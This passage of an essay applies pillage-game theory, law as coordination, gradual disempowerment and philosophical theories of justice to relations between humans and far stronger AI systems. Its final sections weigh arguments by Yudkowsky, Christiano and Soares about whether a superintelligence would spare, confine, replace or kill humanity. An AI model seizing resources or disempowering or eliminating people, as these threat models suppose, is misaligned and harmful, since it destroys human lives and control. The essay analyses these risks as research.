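Even when the core is empty, there may be a stable set. No allocation in a stable set can replace another in the set, but every allocation outside it can be replaced by at least one inside it. Jordan showed that a stable set can represent a balance of power based on shared expectations. Players don't overturn an allocation in the set because they expect that doing so would lead to further robberies and leave them no better off.

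*Stable sets in majority pillage games* (2015) found that games with two or three equally strong players have exactly one stable set. With three players and an empty core, that set consists of the three allocations in which two players each own half and the third owns nothing. So a balance of power doesn't ensure that everyone has something, even among equals.

Kerber and colleagues found the same stable set when the players differed only slightly in strength. When the differences are larger and the core is empty, no stable set exists. In the example with goods worth 0.6, C would need a strength of at least 4.7 to defend a half share against A or B, but its strength is only 1.

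These results are bleak partly because the model is simple. Robbery uses up no resources and always succeeds if the robbers are more powerful, and nobody has to produce the goods. *Power and efficiency in production pillage games* (2009) adds production and finds that the balance of power is usually too delicate to support every efficient allocation, but that a broader concept, the "legitimate set", often can.

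Expectations can also matter when some players are much stronger than others. MacKenzie, Kerber and Rowat (2015), in *Pillage games with multiple stable sets*, constructed games in which a powerful class could overcome everyone else except at a few divisions of wealth, where the weaker players could defend what they had. A seven-player game of this kind can have as many as four stable sets. The players' strengths alone don't determine which stable set prevails, so custom or law could affect who owns what.

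### When an ally is worth defending

The table does not include wealth. A player who looks further ahead than those in the table might defend an ally now to have its help later. Whether B has a reason to defend C depends on how B would fare against A if C were gone.

| Strengths of A, B and C | B against A with C's help | B against A without C | What this means for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 1 | Loses, 6 to 10 | Loses, 5 to 10 | C is no use to B |
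| 6, 5, 2 | Wins, 7 to 6 | Loses, 5 to 6 | B has a reason to defend C |
| 5, 5, 1 | Wins, 6 to 5 | Even, 5 to 5 | A and B can both gain by eliminating C |

In the middle row, suppose B owns 40 and C owns 10. A offers B half of C's property if B helps to destroy C. B would gain 5, but A could then take all 45 from B and couldn't credibly promise not to. B therefore does better to protect C. C is safest when the strongest party could defeat the second strongest alone but not the other two together.

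When A and B are equally strong, C is a danger to both, because either could recruit C against the other. If A and B eliminate C and divide its property, each becomes richer, and neither can rob the other afterwards. C's best hope is that A and B distrust each other too much to cooperate, or that one of them tries to recruit it first.

An alliance protects the weaker party only while the rivalry lasts, as the Tlaxcalans found after helping Cortés defeat the Mexica. Humans could be useful allies to competing AI systems if humans controlled power stations or chip factories. If humans could add only a tiny fraction to either side's strength, they would matter only when the two sides were almost equal.

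### Law as a means of coordination

In a pillage game, the strong can rob a judge. Salib and Goldstein accept that parties to a contract can't credibly promise not to capture or destroy the institutions that enforce it, but they reject the view that law is irrelevant to relations between humans and AI systems.

Salib and Goldstein consider two arguments that law has little effect on behaviour. Realists in international relations argue that states obey international law only when they want to, because no world government enforces it. The legal scholar Robert Ellickson found that neighbours in close-knit communities settle most disputes through informal norms and concern for their reputations, with little help from the law. Salib and Goldstein reply that AI companies, police officers and judges don't operate in anarchy, and that law already influences them. They also expect an economy with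 AI systems to be far too large and impersonal to rely on neighbourly norms.

Their other argument would apply even if law couldn't change anyone's payoffs. A law could still signal that humans meant to cooperate, which matters in a stag hunt. They cite legal scholars, including Richard McAdams, Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast, who have studied how law coordinates people's expectations. Some scholars consider this coordination more important than deterrence.

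The same idea helps explain why courts have power over governments. Suppose a president wants to ignore a court and seize a company, and needs at least 60 of 100 police officers to help. An officer who joins a failed attempt may go to prison, while one who refuses to join a successful attempt may lose their job, so each officer wants to do what most of the others do. If the law clearly forbids the seizure, each officer has reason to expect the others to refuse, and the attempt may fail even though the court has no army. This protects the company's owners, who couldn't have defeated the police themselves.

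But law can coordinate people around an unjust rule just as effectively. If one group has no property rights under the law, officers will expect their colleagues to help rob that group. Coordination also has little effect on a party that needs no help, such as an AI system that could win any war alone. A president with a loyal army of robots wouldn't have to persuade 60 officers. Enforcement by computer code doesn't solve this problem, because it can't stop anyone from seizing the hardware.

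### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that much of society depends on people as the president depends on the police. People influence economies, states and cultures deliberately, for instance by voting, striking or boycotting companies. But these systems also serve people because the systems need human work and thought. Labour has received about 60 percent of American GDP for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP. Businesses therefore sell largely to people who earn their money by working.

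Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate this dependence because they have never seen a society without it. Governments have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide, but they still needed people, who kept some influence over them. A government that failed to meet basic human needs would eventually collapse. If AI systems did most of the work, that limit might disappear.

Suppose, for example, that a government collects 100 in taxes, 80 from workers' earnings and 20 from AI companies' profits. If a quarter of the workers strike, the government loses 20. If earnings provide only 5 and AI profits provide 95, it loses 1.25 from the same strike. Kulveit and colleagues expect a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits to have little incentive to represent its citizens.

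This could happen without an attack, and without anyone making the trade-or-take comparison. Companies that insisted on close human supervision would lose business to faster competitors. Employers also have to pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people but not for AI systems. Workers would have less reason to learn skills that machines seemed likely to acquire, which would make it harder to do without the machines. The companies that profited could then spend more on influencing politics and public opinion, so people might struggle to use the state to protect their economic position.

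Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose the economy grows from 100 to 10,000 while total human income rises from 60 to 300. People can buy more than before, but their share of income has fallen from 60 percent to 3 percent, so their disempowerment is relative. If land prices rise as fast as the economy, however, farmland that cost 1 will cost 100, which is a third of all human income instead of a sixtieth. If people can no longer afford food or housing, their disempowerment is absolute, even though nobody has broken the law. *Seek Peace, Not Values* also lists being outbid by the rich among the fears that remain when peace holds.

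*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which AI replaces workers and people become unable to afford basic necessities. It classifies the danger as unintentional and caused by many systems together. Much of the protection would therefore have to come from managing how society adopts AI and ensuring that people's needs are met.

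A later critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), examines two accounts of gradual disempowerment, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues. It finds that such accounts assume AI will advance without interruption while people lose power. That assumption is open to doubt because chip factories, power grids and governments would still need many people during the transition, and those people could strike, riot or vote for restrictions. Kulveit and colleagues think resistance might fail because AI could give states unprecedented influence over culture and behaviour, making it harder for people to organise. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent gradual disempowerment.

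People could also live well without working if they owned shares in AI companies or received a basic income funded by taxes on those companies. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this might happen, but it requires a state that keeps protecting owners and paying benefits when it no longer needs the recipients. Oil-exporting countries provide some evidence, since their governments can also raise money without relying much on their citizens' work. Several allow their citizens little political influence. Norway, which was already a democracy when it discovered large oil reserves in 1969, has remained one. Rights may therefore last longer if people secure them before the government can do without their labour.

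Hanson's comparison with retirement also looks less reassuring. Retired people keep their pensions and property even though few employers need their work. But they can vote, and many have children who care about them. Younger workers also expect to grow old, so they have a reason to support laws that protect the retired. AI systems would never become human, so they would not have that reason to protect human property.

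## Restraint that does not depend on exchange

A strong party that gains little by trading with the weak, and has no equals whose law it must respect, could still leave them alone because it cares what happens to them or thinks it owes them something. Philosophers disagree about what it would owe them. Those who ground justice in mutual advantage see justice as a set of rules that everyone gains by following, so they have trouble explaining what the strong owe to people with nothing to offer.

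### Justice among rough equals

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that people are roughly equal by nature, because even the weakest can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining others who face the same danger. Everybody therefore has reason to fear everybody else and to accept a ruler who can keep the peace. Hobbes recognised that this reasoning wouldn't apply to someone whom nobody could resist. In his view, irresistible power would itself give its holder the right to rule, which is how he explained God's authority over human beings.

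In *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined rational creatures living among humans, but so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist or make anyone regret mistreating them. Hume thought that people would be obliged to treat these creatures gently out of humanity, but would not "lie under any restraint of justice" towards them, and that the creatures could own nothing. He added that Europeans had been tempted to think of Native Americans in this way, and had often treated them without justice or even humanity. The Europeans were wrong about the facts, since Native nations did fight back. A stronger party may misjudge whether others are helpless when it gains by thinking they are.

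Hume's distinction may sound harsher than he meant it. *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection* (Sugden, 2019) explains that Hume used "justice" for the rules that secure possessions, let people transfer them by consent, and require people to keep promises. He thought that the duties of parents to care for their children and of the rich to help the destitute come from natural feelings instead, but he took them just as seriously. In his time, the law required British parishes to support their poor.

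The source of a duty still matters for predicting what a stronger party will do. Self-interest can lead strangers to respect each other's property even without sympathy. Duties of humanity depend on sympathy, which Hume could take for granted because he was writing about human beings.

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) is probably the best-known modern attempt to derive morality from self-interest. Gauthier argued that rational people would agree to restrain themselves if everyone gained from it, and would keep the agreement with others who were willing to do the same. He also ruled out improving one's disagreement point (what one would have without a deal) by making others worse off, so a stronger party couldn't use what it had seized as a starting position.

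Gauthier defended this limit with a story about slave owners who offer to stop using force if their slaves will keep serving them voluntarily. Both sides would avoid the losses coercion causes, but the freed slaves would have no reason to keep serving once the threat was gone. Owners who want willing cooperation must therefore offer better terms. Owners who lose almost nothing by coercing people don't need willing cooperation, so the story gives them no reason to change. The philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf objects that Gauthier has assumed property rights that the agreement was supposed to produce.

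Even with this limit, Gauthier's theory protects only people who have something to contribute. He wrote that animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". He advised readers who found this shocking to trust the theory over their intuitions.

### A game in which everyone is sometimes weak

Critics consider this a reason to reject such theories, an argument they call the vulnerability objection. *Sharing with the vulnerable* (Eriksson, 2022) says that people can be vulnerable because they produce less than they need to live on, or because they can't do enough harm for anyone to want to buy them off. Humans facing a far more capable AI system could be vulnerable in both ways.

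Vanderschraaf (2011), in *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, replied that justice can benefit everyone who contributes without excluding those who can't. He supports this with a game that has no fixed end. As Eriksson describes the version in his book *Strategic Justice*, it works as follows:

1. In each round, chance decides who will be a provider, an active recipient or an inactive recipient, and pairs providers with recipients. Some people may always be inactive.
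2. The provider produces a good and decides how much of it to offer the recipient.
3. An active recipient can accept the offer or destroy the good. An inactive recipient can only take what the provider gives.
4. A provider who offers an innocent person less than half becomes guilty. Everyone else is innocent.
5. Providers give half to innocent recipients and nothing to guilty ones. Active recipients reject every offer from a guilty provider, however generous it is.

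An inactive recipient can't punish a greedy provider, but other people do so in later rounds.

An example with invented numbers shows why able people might accept these rules. Suppose the value of a share of the good is the square root of its size, so the whole good is worth 1 and half is worth about 0.71. Of 100 people, 10 are always inactive. In each round, 50 of the other 90 are providers, 20 are active recipients and 20 are inactive, perhaps because they are ill.

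| Whom providers share with | Average for an able person | Average for a person who is always inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Active recipients only | 0.65 | 0 |
| Everyone | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Everyone except those who are always inactive | 0.74 | 0 |

Able people do better by sharing with everyone than only with active recipients, because under the narrower rule they would get nothing when they were ill. A provider who kept everything from an inactive recipient would gain 0.29 once and then lose about 0.37 in each later round, so sharing is worthwhile if the discount factor is at least about 0.44.

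Vanderschraaf also considers an unlucky person who faces an inactive recipient every time he is a provider. This person still gains from sharing with everyone if he is inactive more than 29.29 percent of the time. The square-root assumption gives the same figure for someone who is a provider whenever he isn't inactive. With sharing, he gets 0.71 in every round, instead of 1 when he is a provider and nothing when he is inactive.

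The last row of the table illustrates Eriksson's main objection. Able people do best by sharing with each other and excluding anyone who will never be able to contribute, and they can usually tell who those people are. She accepts that punishment could sustain sharing with everyone, but it could sustain almost any other rule too. Vanderschraaf doesn't explain why self-interested people would choose a rule that makes them worse off. The problem is greater if the stronger party never expects to be weak. An AI system that was always a provider would gain nothing from a rule that required providers to share.

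Some philosophers have replied that vulnerable people contribute more than it seems. Whether someone is disabled depends partly on their surroundings, since a person who can't walk can do many more jobs in a building with ramps. But Eriksson points out that self-interested people would pay for ramps only if the extra work was worth more than the ramps cost. Vulnerable people might also offer love and companionship. She finds this unattractive as a basis for justice, because people whose lives depended on making someone else feel loved would be in no position to object to abuse. The same would be true of humans whom an AI system kept for their company.

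Vanderschraaf could drop the requirement that people contribute. Eriksson thinks this brings in a moral assumption from outside the theory, and Weithman (2021), in *Justice & its motives*, has a similar worry. Vanderschraaf thinks the greater danger is that the theory could then include too much, since it might also protect embryos and some animals.

Van Schoelandt (2022), in *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, distinguishes three claims about justice based on mutual advantage: that it can't protect the vulnerable, that it doesn't guarantee their protection, and that it probably won't protect them. Vanderschraaf's game answers the claim that protection is impossible. Van Schoelandt concedes that there is no guarantee, and leaves the likelihood of protection, which matters most to anyone living beside a much stronger party, to further research.

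Sugden gives a more modest account of how the able might come to protect everyone else. Before the welfare state, workers in some British communities held collections for colleagues too ill to work. In his model, members contribute only for a sick worker in good standing, and they lose their own good standing if they fail to contribute when they should. The group could decide that people who can never contribute are always in good standing. The able members still do better by following the rule than by breaking it, as long as there aren't too many people who can never contribute and the group is likely to stay together.

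Sugden doesn't consider this arrangement mutually advantageous, because no able worker would make such a deal with one of these people alone. He suggests that the group might include them out of humanity, or because the rule "everyone who is well should contribute" easily becomes "everyone who is well should contribute if they can". Concern or habit would then create the protection, and self-interest would help maintain it. But self-interest does this only among people who need each other's help. A single dominant party wouldn't lose anyone's help by abandoning the weak, so it would need another reason to protect them.

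### The price of sunlight

Yudkowsky disputes the idea that a superintelligence would leave humans alone because the solar system is so large that it wouldn't need the Earth. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth would mean giving up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the energy it could collect. The same fraction of $170 billion, which he takes to be the French businessman Bernard Arnault's fortune, is about $77, and Arnault wouldn't give $77 to everyone who asked for it.

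Yudkowsky argues that a low price isn't a reason to buy something. Arnault could easily spend $77 on a cookie, but he would do so only if he wanted it and couldn't get it more cheaply elsewhere. Random generosity wouldn't help much either. Arnault's fortune would cover about 2.2 billion gifts of $77, and there are far more possible uses for $77 than that. Yudkowsky accepts that rich people give to charity, but they choose causes that matter to them.

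His comparison leaves out that people on Earth already have their sunlight, whereas somebody who asks Arnault for $77 wants a gift. Many people would consider that difference important. In the human version of the shared-pool experiment described earlier, powerful players took much less when the money had recently belonged to the others. An AI system trained on human writing might pick up this reluctance to take what belongs to someone else, but it wouldn't have it just because it would lose little by leaving Earth its sunlight.

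A superintelligence might also be content with much less than the Sun's entire output. Yudkowsky replies that if a company built an AI system that moved to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. This is a good reason to expect companies to keep building ambitious systems, but a weaker reason to expect those systems to have unlimited ambitions, since a system can work hard on the tasks people give it without wanting all the energy in the solar system.

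### Whether slight concern is enough

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that even a slight concern for humans could save them, because sparing them would take so few of an AI system's resources. He made this argument in a discussion of Nate Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*, which is about an AI system that doesn't care about humans at all. As in his paper with Benson-Tilsen, Soares argues that such a system could use the Earth's resources as well as distant ones. He adds that it would have a reason to get rid of people who had already built one superintelligence and might build a rival.

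Christiano guesses that killing everyone would increase an AI system's resources by only one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. Keeping the Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month. A trillionth of humanity's income is roughly $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting nature and helping strangers they hardly care about. A similarly slight concern for humans could outweigh the resources an AI system would gain by killing everyone. Christiano still thinks the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people is around 50 percent.

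A simple utility function shows how much concern is necessary. Suppose an AI system's utility is

U = R + wH,

where R is the fraction of all available resources that it uses for its own purposes, H is 1 if humans survive and 0 if they don't, and w is the weight it puts on their survival. If sparing humans costs a fraction c of the resources, the system gets 1 − c + w by sparing them and 1 by using everything itself. It therefore spares them if w is greater than c.

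| Situation | Weight on human survival needed |
|---|---|
| Christiano's lowest estimate | 1 in a trillion |
| Leaving a gap for the Earth's sunlight | 0.45 in a billion |
| The same, with a one-in-a-billion chance that humans cost the system everything | 1.45 in a billion |
| Sparing humans lowers the chance of winning a contest for everything by 1 percentage point | 1 in 100 |
| The system has only the Earth, and humans need a tenth of its resources | 1 in 10 |

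The last two rows use invented figures, but they show why the timing of the system's decision matters. The weight it needs is about 22 million times greater in the contest than in the sunlight example. Christiano considers conflict between AI systems the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Expanding a few days sooner would hardly increase the total resources available to AI systems, but it could give one of them a much larger share. A system that would spare the Earth once it controlled the Sun might therefore destroy humanity before it gained that control.

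The fear that humans might build a rival is less of an obstacle to restraint if guarding them takes few resources. Christiano estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep the risk from humans below one in a billion with less than a trillionth of its resources. Another participant in the discussion suggested that several superintelligent guards for each person would use little energy compared with that person's body. Humans might survive under such guards, but they would have very little freedom.

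Very slight concern might also save people without saving the Earth. A system that put a weight of one in a trillion on human survival wouldn't give up the Earth's sunlight, which is 450 trillionths of the Sun's output, but it might find a way to keep people alive with less energy. At 100 watts each, 8 billion human bodies use about two parts in a million billion of the Sun's output, although growing their food would take considerably more. A trillionth of the Sun's output is about 380 terawatts, roughly twenty times as much energy as humanity uses now. The system could therefore use that trillionth to keep everyone alive in artificial habitats and use the Earth's sunlight for something else.

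Soares instead argues that an AI system might care about something similar to humans without caring about the people who exist. Suppose it puts a weight of one in a million on the survival of existing humans, and two in a million on creatures it could design to replace them using the same resources. It would replace the humans, even though it valued their survival more than 2,000 times as much as the sunlight they need. Soares compares this with people who want to protect nature but might also change it to end the suffering of wild animals.

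Christiano says that slight preferences could decide whether humans survive, so a system with a small dislike of humans might kill them even if it gained no resources by doing so. His argument makes survival depend more on the system's attitude to humans and less on the value of what they own.

Researchers disagree about how likely AI systems are to have the right kind of concern. Soares thinks that making a system care even slightly about humans, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, would be almost as hard as giving it good values in general. Christiano expects the preferences of most minds to be messy, and sees many ways a system could come to care a little about the civilisation that created it. Human behaviour gives Christiano's view some support, since people often care about animals that can do nothing for them. But people also raise and kill billions of animals a year for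 food, mostly because they like the taste of meat.
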